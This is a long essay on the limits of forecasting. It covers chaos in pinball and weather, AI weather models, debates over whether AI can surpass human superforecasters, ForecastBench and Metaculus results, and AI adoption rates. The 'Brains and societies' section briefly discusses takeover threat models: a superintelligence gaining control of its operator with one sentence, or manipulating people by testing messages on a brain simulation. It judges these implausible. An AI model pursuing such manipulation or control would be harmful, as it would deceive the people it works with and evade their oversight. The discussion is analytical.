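Quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain the more precisely anyone fixes its position, so better equipment can't remove the uncertainty. The ball's path on a real table, with its slope and bumpers, is even harder to predict.

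The number of predictable bounces is roughly log(2 cm/error)/log 5, where "error" is the error in the ball's starting position. Predicting one more bounce therefore requires knowing the starting position about five times more precisely.

| Error in starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| 0.0000001 mm (an atom) | 11.9 |

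A machine that measured the ball's position to the width of an atom would be a million times more precise than a person measuring to a tenth of a millimeter, but it would predict fewer than four times as many bounces.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) finds the same pattern in a simple equation, in which each value is the previous one squared, minus 1.9. Measuring the starting value a million times more precisely extends an accurate forecast from 49 steps to 74. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. That conclusion is too strong, because most forecasting errors don't come from imprecise measurement of a system with known rules. Forecasts can also keep improving despite logarithmic returns. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that short-range weather forecasts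 have improved steadily for decades, and guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder.

### Weather

The two-week limit on weather forecasts goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. More detailed simulations have since put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics, according to a review of this work in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025).

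Weather is harder to predict than pinball in one respect. In pinball, every tenfold gain in precision lets us predict about 1.4 more bounces, but in weather, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. This is because errors in small features such as gusts grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems, and then spread to the large ones. If halving the error once added four days to the forecast, halving it again added two, and so on, no amount of precision could add more than eight days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect.

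Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the estimated state of the atmosphere until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the ten-day forecast error by 86%. A smaller set of forecasts, tuned over 32 days, kept some skill for 33 days. But they could find these starting conditions only because they already knew the next few weeks' weather. Some of the adjustments probably also corrected for GraphCast's own flaws, since the same starting conditions reduced the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%.

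AI weather models may also be the wrong tool for measuring how far ahead the weather can be predicted. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such models do not reproduce the butterfly effect, and that this helps to explain why they forecast so well. Their training data leave out small, fast features of the weather. The models learn how these features affect large weather systems on average, but not the rapid error growth that comes with them. A version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while one that advances an hour at a time, and so learned from more detailed data, gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

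The success of these models is also a reason to be cautious about claims that something is unpredictable. One earlier estimate was that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. AI models have done it with about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what came next, whereas the AI models learn general patterns. The pinball limit is more secure because it depends on how precisely anyone can measure the ball, not on the method of prediction.

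### Brains and societies

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and prediction errors then typically nearly triple in less than a second. Even an extremely accurate copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. This makes some superintelligence scenarios implausible, such as one in which a machine gains control by saying a single sentence to its operator and correctly predicting the long chain of consequences. It would also be hard for a machine to manipulate someone by testing thousands of messages on a simulation of that person's brain.

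But predicting what people do rarely requires predicting what their neurons do. Someone who has caught the same train every working day for a year will probably catch it tomorrow. AI Impacts accepts that much behavior is predictable, either because the relevant parts of the brain do not behave chaotically or because the chaos averages out.

Averages are often all that a forecaster needs. Anyone can look up how many rainy days to expect in Paris next spring, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day. If a fraudulent email deceives 3% of its readers, the sender can make money without knowing which 3%. But Heninger and Johnson warn that in more complicated chaotic systems, the averages can also change unpredictably. For example, the share of readers the email deceives might fall to almost nothing after one television report.

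It is much harder to show that whole societies are chaotic. Small accidents do sometimes affect large events. In July 2024 a bullet grazed Donald Trump's ear. If it had hit a few centimeters further in, the presidential election would have had a different candidate. But most accidents have no lasting effect on a country. A voter who oversleeps on election day almost never changes the result. AI Impacts thinks markets are probably chaotic to some extent, but considers it a bigger obstacle to prediction that traders act on the patterns they find, which tends to make the patterns disappear.

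### What chaos leaves open

Heninger claims that chaos puts a low ceiling on performance at some tasks. Critics of the chaos argument reply that people live in the same chaotic world and have still eradicated smallpox and landed on the moon, so chaos can't prevent a machine from achieving great things either. This rebuts the claim that chaos makes superintelligence impossible or useless, but not Heninger's narrower claim. Heninger anticipated the objection with the example of professional pinball players, who can't predict the ball's path between the disks but are much better than beginners because they avoid that part of the table. They catch the ball with a flipper, aim carefully at a ramp that scores well, and wait for the ramp to return the ball.

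AI Impacts compares three games to show when extra intelligence helps. It doesn't help in tic-tac-toe, because people already play perfectly, or in predicting how a ball will bounce between pinball disks, because nobody can do that for long. It helps a great deal in chess, where machines now play far better than people. AI Impacts thinks enough of the world is like chess that people using narrower AI probably couldn't compete with a superintelligent system, contrary to what Barak and Edelman argued.

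The critics also say there is no good reason to think that people have already found most of the patterns in the world. The surprising success of AI weather models supports this claim, at least for fields with plenty of data. It is much weaker evidence about politics, where each crisis differs from the last and there may be only a few dozen comparable cases.

Their third point is that people can sometimes control a chaotic system without predicting it. A double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first, swings chaotically. But shaking its pivot up and down fast enough can hold both arms upright, and this doesn't require knowing how the pendulum would otherwise have swung.

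This is a good objection to the idea that unpredictability keeps people safe. But control requires constant observation and the power to intervene, and it becomes much harder when someone else opposes it. A machine might have that power if it ran a country's electricity grid, but not if it only gave advice. Institutions also rely on control where prediction fails, as when stock exchanges halt trading during a crash they did not foresee. Control therefore helps whoever already has authority and resources, which for now means human institutions more than machines.

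### Markets against simple models

Nobody can calculate a limit for elections or wars the way Heninger did for pinball. Researchers instead look at how much forecasts improve when forecasters become more sophisticated. If an event has a probability p, given everything anyone could find out, then someone who gives it a probability q should expect a Brier score of

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term comes from irreducible uncertainty and the second from the forecaster's error. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and someone who says 60% scores 0.22. The ten-point mistake adds only 0.01 to the score, and the remaining 0.21 is irreducible.

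*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting markets with simple statistical models on over 7,000 football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. The football model began with the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and added half the difference between the two teams' recent winning percentages. If the home team had won 75% of its last 16 games and the visitors 50%, the model gave the home team a 70.5% chance. The film model used only the number of screens showing a film and the number of web searches for it.

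| | Market | Simple model | Same forecast every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, typical error in winning margin | 13.3 points | 13.7 points | 14.5 points |
| Baseball, Brier score | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Films, typical error in opening revenue | Factor of 1.9 | Factor of 2.0 | Factor of 6.7 |

The markets' errors were about 3% smaller than the simple model's for football and 6% smaller for films, measured on a logarithmic scale. Goel and colleagues suggested there may be "rather severe limits to prediction". They doubted that such small gains would matter much in politics or business, where people make decisions less often than they place bets and the decisions have many other sources of error.

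But two methods can perform equally well either because both are close to the limit or because both miss the same things. Gamblers in 2010 may have lacked information or methods that a better forecaster would use. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also objects in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that sports are a poor guide to other subjects, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. He says they do this because nobody would watch a sport with a predictable winner.

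Goel and colleagues had tested this objection by looking only at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The markets' typical error was 13.0 to 13.2 points and the simple model's was 13.5, so the markets' lead was still small. Alexander replies that geopolitics is different. On Metaculus, the Brier scores of professional forecasters are 0.13 better than those of someone who always says 50%, while the football markets were only 0.04 better. The larger gap shows that geopolitical questions are more predictable than football, but it doesn't show that anyone could do much better than the professionals. Many of the questions may be easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

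### Alexander's estimate of the room left

Alexander then estimated how good the best possible AI forecaster could be, using a scale on which the average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. Alexander had no way to measure the limit directly, so he used three analogies.

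| Assumed size of AI's final lead over the best people | Best possible score | Average forecast for events that happen | How often the AI picks the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead of markets over simple models | 56 | 54% | 64% |
| The lead of Samotsvety over professional forecasters | 65 | 56% | 67% |
| The lead of chess programs over human champions | 85 | 62% | 74% |

The third column gives Alexander's estimates, from 54% to 62%, of the average probability an AI would give to events that a market puts at 50% and that then happen. These averages include cases where the AI put the chance below 50%, so they understate how often it would pick the right side. Suppose a calibrated AI gives each event that the market puts at 50% either a 64% or a 36% chance. Among the events that happen, it will have given a 64% chance to 64% of them and a 36% chance to the rest, for an average of 0.64²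 + 0.36², or about 54%. The last column applies the same calculation to each estimate. Even on the lowest estimate, the AI would pick the right side 64% of the time on these questions. That is a much larger edge than the 54% accuracy that multiplied a gambler's money 25-fold over 1,000 bets.

The estimates are very rough. Alexander describes some of the numbers behind them as napkin math, done partly with AI help, and gives no formula for converting scores into percentages. Small changes in the inputs can also change the result a lot. The chess analogy adds three times Samotsvety's lead over the professionals to Samotsvety's own score. This gives 95 if Samotsvety scores 50, but only 55 if Samotsvety scores 40. Alexander's 85 falls between the two.

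The chess analogy can't show how much of politics is predictable, because everything that matters in a chess game is visible on the board and nothing happens by chance. The gap between champions and chess programs shows only that people can be far from the limit of a skill. Alexander gives only about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

Daniel Reeves, one of Goel's co-authors, thinks that is too high. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves argues that most things people want to forecast are about as hard to predict as next month's weather, so AI will become only slightly better than people at it. Reeves limits this claim to the next couple of years and allows that a true superintelligence might be different.

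### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The best-known prediction that AI will not get far ahead of people comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that there are relatively few real-world mental tasks in which people fall far short of what is possible. Chess is one, because it rewards fast calculation. They think many other tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that people are already close to that limit.

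They apply this to forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

These terms are open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. They also don't say how large a lead would be meaningful. Suppose an AI picked the right side on 64% of the questions that a team of superforecasters rated 50-50. A hedge fund would consider that a huge advantage, but a foreign minister who faces one such decision a year might hardly notice it. The phrase "simple automated tools" is also vague. If it includes a good AI forecaster, the AI being tested could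 hardly beat the human team using it.

The prediction that AI won't become much better at forecasting than superforecasters has not clearly failed so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has caught up on one benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that the benchmark tests the geopolitical judgment its clients need, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer. Even parity would be consistent with the prediction.

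Alexander and Reeves disagree about what it would mean if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander calls their prediction a great test case that one or two years should settle. He thinks that if AI forecasting stops improving at about the level of the best people, AI may also stop there in other skills, such as research. Reeves thinks this gives their theory too much credit. He compares it to arguing that superintelligence won't matter because no machine can beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure chance. Reeves has the better argument, because Claude's part in the Riemann proof shows that AI can already do important research in mathematics, so a ceiling in forecasting would be little evidence of one in research. But if AI far surpassed the best human forecasters, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan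 and Kapoor's claim that people are already near the limit.

### Chance, secrets and missing knowledge

The disagreement is partly about which questions are typical. Some outcomes depend mostly on chance, while others look uncertain only because nobody has worked out the answer yet or the people who know it are keeping it secret.

| Question | Main source of uncertainty | What would improve a forecast |
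|---|---|---|
| Which of two equal teams will win on Sunday? | Accidents during the game | Almost nothing |
| Will it rain in a given town in six weeks? | Tiny measurement errors that grow | Seasonal averages, but only slightly |
| Will a government invade its neighbor next month? | Leaders' secret and changeable intentions | Spies and satellite pictures |
| Does a program have a flaw that lets attackers in? | Nobody has checked the code well enough | More analysis |
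| Is a mathematical conjecture true? | Nobody has found a proof | More thought |

Greater intelligence helps a forecaster most on the last two questions, because the code or the mathematics already determines the answer. On the question about the invasion, access to intercepted messages might help more than better reasoning.

Many important questions combine these sources of uncertainty. Alexander suggests that chance may play almost no part in whether AI takes most human jobs by 2050, because someone who understood both AI and economics well enough could work out the answer. Better understanding would help, but the answer also depends on laws not yet written and elections decades away.

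The balance also changes with time. Two years before an election, the candidates may not have declared and the next recession may not have begun, so even a perfect analyst would be very uncertain. By the day before the vote, most people have made up their minds, and a large, accurate poll can remove most of the uncertainty.

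## Tests of AI systems as forecasters

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The evidence comes mainly from two projects. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, uses thousands of questions, but its superforecasters answered questions only in 2024. Metaculus gives professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions at the same time, but each tournament has only about a hundred.

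### How ForecastBench works

The quickest way to test an AI forecaster is to ask about events that happened after its training data end. But developers can misjudge where the data end, and a search engine may return an article written after the event. Metaculus distrusts such results. Its review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a system that narrowly beat the Metaculus crowd on 177 old questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The system won only after its developers applied a statistical correction to its forecasts but not to the crowd's, and an informal check on other questions failed to reproduce the result.

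*AIA Forecaster* (2025) also reported that an AI system had matched expert forecasters. The system scored 0.108 on questions from two past rounds of ForecastBench, and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111. Its developers estimated that leaked information affected 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test against betting markets, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the markets were more accurate.

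ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids leaks by using only questions that nobody can answer yet. A program gathers questions every night, and the institute releases a new set every two weeks. AI teams have 24 hours to reply, too little time to research so many questions by hand.

A set now has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes by filling in templates from public records. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives the example of whether the Philippines will have more riots in a certain 30-day period than in an average 30 days of the previous year. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. For these, entrants on the main leaderboard see the market's price as it stood ten days before the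 deadline, which can be read as a probability. The human forecasters saw it too.

The superforecasters answered 200 questions in July 2024, and today's systems answer different ones. Comparing Brier scores directly would be unfair if one set were harder, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score on the day of the deadline from the forecaster's. A forecaster who scores 0.08 when the market scored 0.10 gets an adjusted score of −0.02.

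Dataset questions have no market, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of forecasters who answered several sets. Suppose an older model averages 0.12 on the 2024 questions and 0.15 on new ones. The new questions appear 0.03 harder, so a new system that scores 0.13 on them receives an adjusted score of about 0.10. This works only if the older model still forecasts as well as it did before. If its knowledge is out of date, the institute will overestimate the difficulty of the new questions and adjust newer systems' scores too generously. The institute therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty once its training data are more than a year old.

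### From a clear human lead to parity

In 2024, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best language models. Even when the models could read news articles, they were only about as accurate as the median of a group of people with little or no forecasting experience.

By October 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

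The institute then let outside teams enter systems that used any tools they liked. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two of these systems had cut the gap with superforecasters to 0.017. One came from xAI, which let its Grok model search the web and averaged eight of its forecasts. The other, from the forecasting company Cassi, splits a question into smaller ones, collects recent news on each and combines the forecasts of several models.

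In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably matched the accuracy of superforecasters. Its test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's latest system, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is low enough to show a difference in accuracy, but that doesn't prove the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them in preliminary results. If the institute is right, systems reached parity about four months before the date it had projected.

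The scores were almost identical when Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, looked at them in the autumn. Superforecasters had 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. These figures are on a newer scale, the Brier Index, which is

100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Someone who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. A forecaster who gives a 68.9% chance to everything that happens, and 31.1% to everything that doesn't, scores 68.9. So the best people and machines both score closer to 50 than to 100, although nobody knows how much of the remaining error is avoidable.

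Harford puts language models without special tuning at just over 61, slightly below ordinary people. This seems to contradict the October 2025 result, in which models overtook the public. The results probably differ because those models had access to market prices.

### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment, the main critic of the parity claim, sells human forecasts, but companies that support the claim have just as much at stake. For example, Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) promotes a forecasting model that customers can run in their own cloud. So it is better to judge the objections on their merits than by who makes them.

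One objection is that the human scores understate what superforecasters can do. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters answered a large number of questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams. About eight people answered each question. A basic commercial job uses at least 16, who discuss their forecasts and update them as news arrives. The objection is serious because teams beat individuals in the original Good Judgment tournament. AI has matched superforecasters who were rushed and working alone, which may be much easier than matching them at their best.

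The comparison arguably favored the humans. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's October article noted that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. This objection applies to GPT-4.5 but less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

The choice of questions probably favors AI. The institute accepts that dataset questions suit machines, because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something happens. The question templates are public, so developers can practice on them. Good Judgment complains that some market questions suit machines in the same way, such as one on whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Only a small share of the questions has resolved so far, and most of those had short deadlines.

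With hundreds of entries, some will also do well by luck. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster predicts that an entry will eventually beat the superforecasters' score "by chance". Something like this happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, three of the four ranked below them.

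### What systems add to the market price

A system can also score well on market questions by copying the price, as GPT-4.5 mostly did. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, measured how much seeing the market price improves models' forecasts. The institute runs its own models with and without the price. Without it, they scored about 51.5 on the Brier Index, hardly better than always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to the price made their forecasts worse overall.

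Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown, which is slightly unfair because the benchmark's scoring uses the price on the day of the deadline, which is ten days newer and more accurate. Still, about three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

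The two that came closest to beating the market were Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

| | Score relative to the market (lower is better) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.022 | −0.040 to −0.006 |
| Superforecasters | −0.017 | −0.035 to −0.002 |

Dominus thinks these two results can be taken at face value because other people had singled out both before the reanalysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited before anyone knew how they would do. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was at the top of the same leaderboard. Cassi's first place means little anyway, because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved and the difference between the two is tiny compared with the uncertainty.

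Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) finds that the information general-purpose models added to the market price stayed near zero over 25 rounds and did not increase as the models got larger. The superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round for which the institute has released their forecasts.

Using the market price is still good forecasting. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the price and reconsiders if the two are far apart. In the January results, this step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of its gap to the superforecasters at the time. But to plan better than an institution, an AI system needs information the institution lacks, and market prices are available to both.

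A test by the Financial Times, which Good Judgment summarizes, found the same weakness. An AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market but no better, and it relied heavily on market prices. Before the Fed's meeting in September 2025, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it a little above 90% and the AI at one point put it below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.006, so one such success is weak evidence of greater skill.

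Superforecasters beat a market again in November 2026. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that they had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket. (Both scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, which was still undecided. If the Republican won, the superforecasters' lead was larger.) Iowa, where they gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%, accounts for about 40% of the gap. The comparison included no AI system.

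The Forecasting Research Institute warned that its comparison gets less reliable as the human forecasts age and that rankings could change as more questions resolve. It also said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned to question superforecasters again in the autumn of 2026. In mid-October Harford reported that it was still collecting their forecasts, and discussions of AI forecasting in November still relied on the July results.

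### Professionals against bots

Metaculus's tournaments avoid the problem of an old human baseline because ten professional forecasters and a large number of AI bots forecast the same events at the same time. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then compares the professionals' median forecast with that of the ten best bots. It picks those bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot that was picked because it got lucky has no advantage in the comparison. Typical questions in early 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

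For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero means the two groups did equally well. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the right answer about 82% as much probability as the professionals did.

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
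|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | Not significant (p = 0.94) |

For the first year, the bots showed no sign of catching up with the professionals. Almost the whole gap then closed between mid-2025 and early 2026, which anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have missed. In July 2026, Good Judgment answered the parity claim by citing the professionals' large lead on Metaculus. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results two months later, in September.

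The professionals still had an advantage in the spring that the average does not show. They did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. According to Metaculus, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did so in the next tournament. The bots also vary widely in quality. A team of all 274 scored −12.1 against the professionals, so a customer who picks an AI forecaster at random may get a poor one.

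Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026 one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130, but only 54 people had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot ranked below the middle of that group. Specialized bots did better, and one from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks the two are close, though he regards such tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

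The Metaculus results make the parity claim considerably more believable because they support the same conclusion without relying on the 2024 baseline or the difficulty adjustment. However, they cover only questions with short deadlines, and they do not compare AI systems with unaided people, since top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis.

### Trading profits

If AI systems forecast better than markets, they should be able to make money. Two founders of forecasting companies told Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that their systems do. One, from Preseen, said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The other, from FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25% with investments chosen to cancel out general rises and falls in share prices. Both founders sell AI forecasts, and people whose bots lost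 money have less reason to talk about it.

If the figures are right, luck is a poor explanation for the first claim. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever turning $35 into $2 million. Alexander acknowledges that the stock-market result is much easier to get by luck.

Such a profit is consistent with the finding that almost no system beats the market price on ForecastBench. Entrants there have to forecast every question, including those where the price is already right, while a trader can bet only where the price looks wrong. An AI can check hundreds of small markets a week for such mistakes, whereas a person would need several hours for each one. So the profits may come more from speed and thoroughness than from better judgment about any one event.

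These trading profits also don't keep growing. Alexander asked the Preseen founder whether he could multiply his money by the same factor over the next seven months. The founder said no, because he had already used his AI to make the easy profits on Kalshi and people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

### Can people share the advantage?

An institution doesn't need to forecast better than an AI system if it can use one. In the main experiment on people using AI to forecast, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 991 people answered six forecasting questions with a chatbot's help. One group had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo that was told to forecast like a superforecaster. Another group's assistant was also based on GPT-4 Turbo but was told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. A control group had a weaker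 model that gave no numerical forecasts.

The people with GPT-4 Turbo were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group, a result that *AI forecasting in 2026* cites as a reason to expect human forecasters to keep improving too. Surprisingly, the deliberately bad assistant also helped. Perhaps people ignored its worst advice, or talking a question through is useful even with a poor adviser. With only six questions, one unusual outcome can change the results a lot, and one question did greatly affect the comparison between the two assistants.

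The participants were also not experts, and the model is now old. A more useful experiment for a government today would test its analysts alone, the best AI system alone, and the analysts using that system, all on the same questions. If the analysts overrule the system mostly when it is right, they will make the forecasts worse, and human help may stop being useful, as it did in chess.

Access to forecasts is unlikely to be the obstacle. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Alexander paid FutureSearch $8 to estimate the chance that Americans' rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040, and got an answer of 7% in five minutes. Preseen's system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The three forecasts are close, so a small charity or a town council can now buy roughly the forecast that only a large organization could afford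 before, though the agreement doesn't show that any of them is right. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems.

### Questions the tests leave out

In all of these tests, the AI systems answered questions that someone else had written. A finance ministry worried about a banking crisis first has to decide which banks, warning signs and dates to ask about. In trial runs, Good Judgment found that AI systems wrote questions that were ambiguous or relied on data that did not exist. Good Judgment earns money from writing such questions, but it is right that their quality matters, because an accurate answer to the wrong question can leave a government as unprepared as having no answer.

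Decision-makers also want to know what would happen if they acted, and AI has been worse at predicting this. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another occurs, such as a stock-market crash if the Democrats win an election. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it around late 2025. Experts told Alexander that AI has probably improved since but is still behind top superforecasters.

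Even a good conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. For example, voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, and the economy may then stay bad whoever wins. A Democratic victory would then correctly predict a weak economy without causing it. Nobody can rerun an election to check, so the institute is testing AI on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilizations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

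Like people, AI forecasters have difficulty predicting AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

De Neufville points out that a single probability is hard to act on, because decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. AI could help, since it can answer as many follow-up questions as they like. Harford worries about handing forecasting over to AI, because a probability can't replace planning exercises, in which experts and decision-makers think through together what might go wrong.

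The most important thing missing from these tests of AI forecasting is an opponent who reacts. A bot's forecast in a tournament doesn't affect the number of riots in the Philippines. But suppose an army's AI correctly predicts that the enemy will attack through a certain valley. The army moves its troops there, and the enemy sees them and attacks somewhere else. The forecast would get a poor Brier score, although it may have saved the valley. To measure this skill, researchers would have to let two sides respond to each other many times and record which did better. Traders on Kalshi do something similar with real money, and the winner's easy profits there ran out within months.

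## Data on how quickly AI is adopted

The strongest reason to think there will be time to respond is that people have to use an AI system before it can take anyone's job or misdiagnose a patient. Even if capabilities improve faster than anyone predicts, many of their effects will spread only as fast as organizations change the way they work.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor develop this argument in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay by separating four things that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which its use spreads. They say their argument holds even if AI greatly speeds up invention, because the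 later stages depend on how quickly people and organizations can change. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

Their main example comes from the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years electricity did little for productivity. At first, factory owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. The big gains came only when they rearranged factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. They had to learn this by trial and error, so better motors alone would not have brought the gains much sooner.

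Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They once listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals shows why caution makes sense. It was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

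*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique, argues that slow adoption reflects institutions more than AI, and that search engines and smartphones, which became popular within years, are better comparisons than older technologies. The comparison is fair for chatbots, which anyone with a phone can use without rebuilding anything. But an employee who asks a chatbot for help is more like a factory owner who installed a new motor without rebuilding the factory.

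### How many businesses and workers use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*) to about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, which immediately raised the figure to more than 17%. The latest figure is 25.0% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

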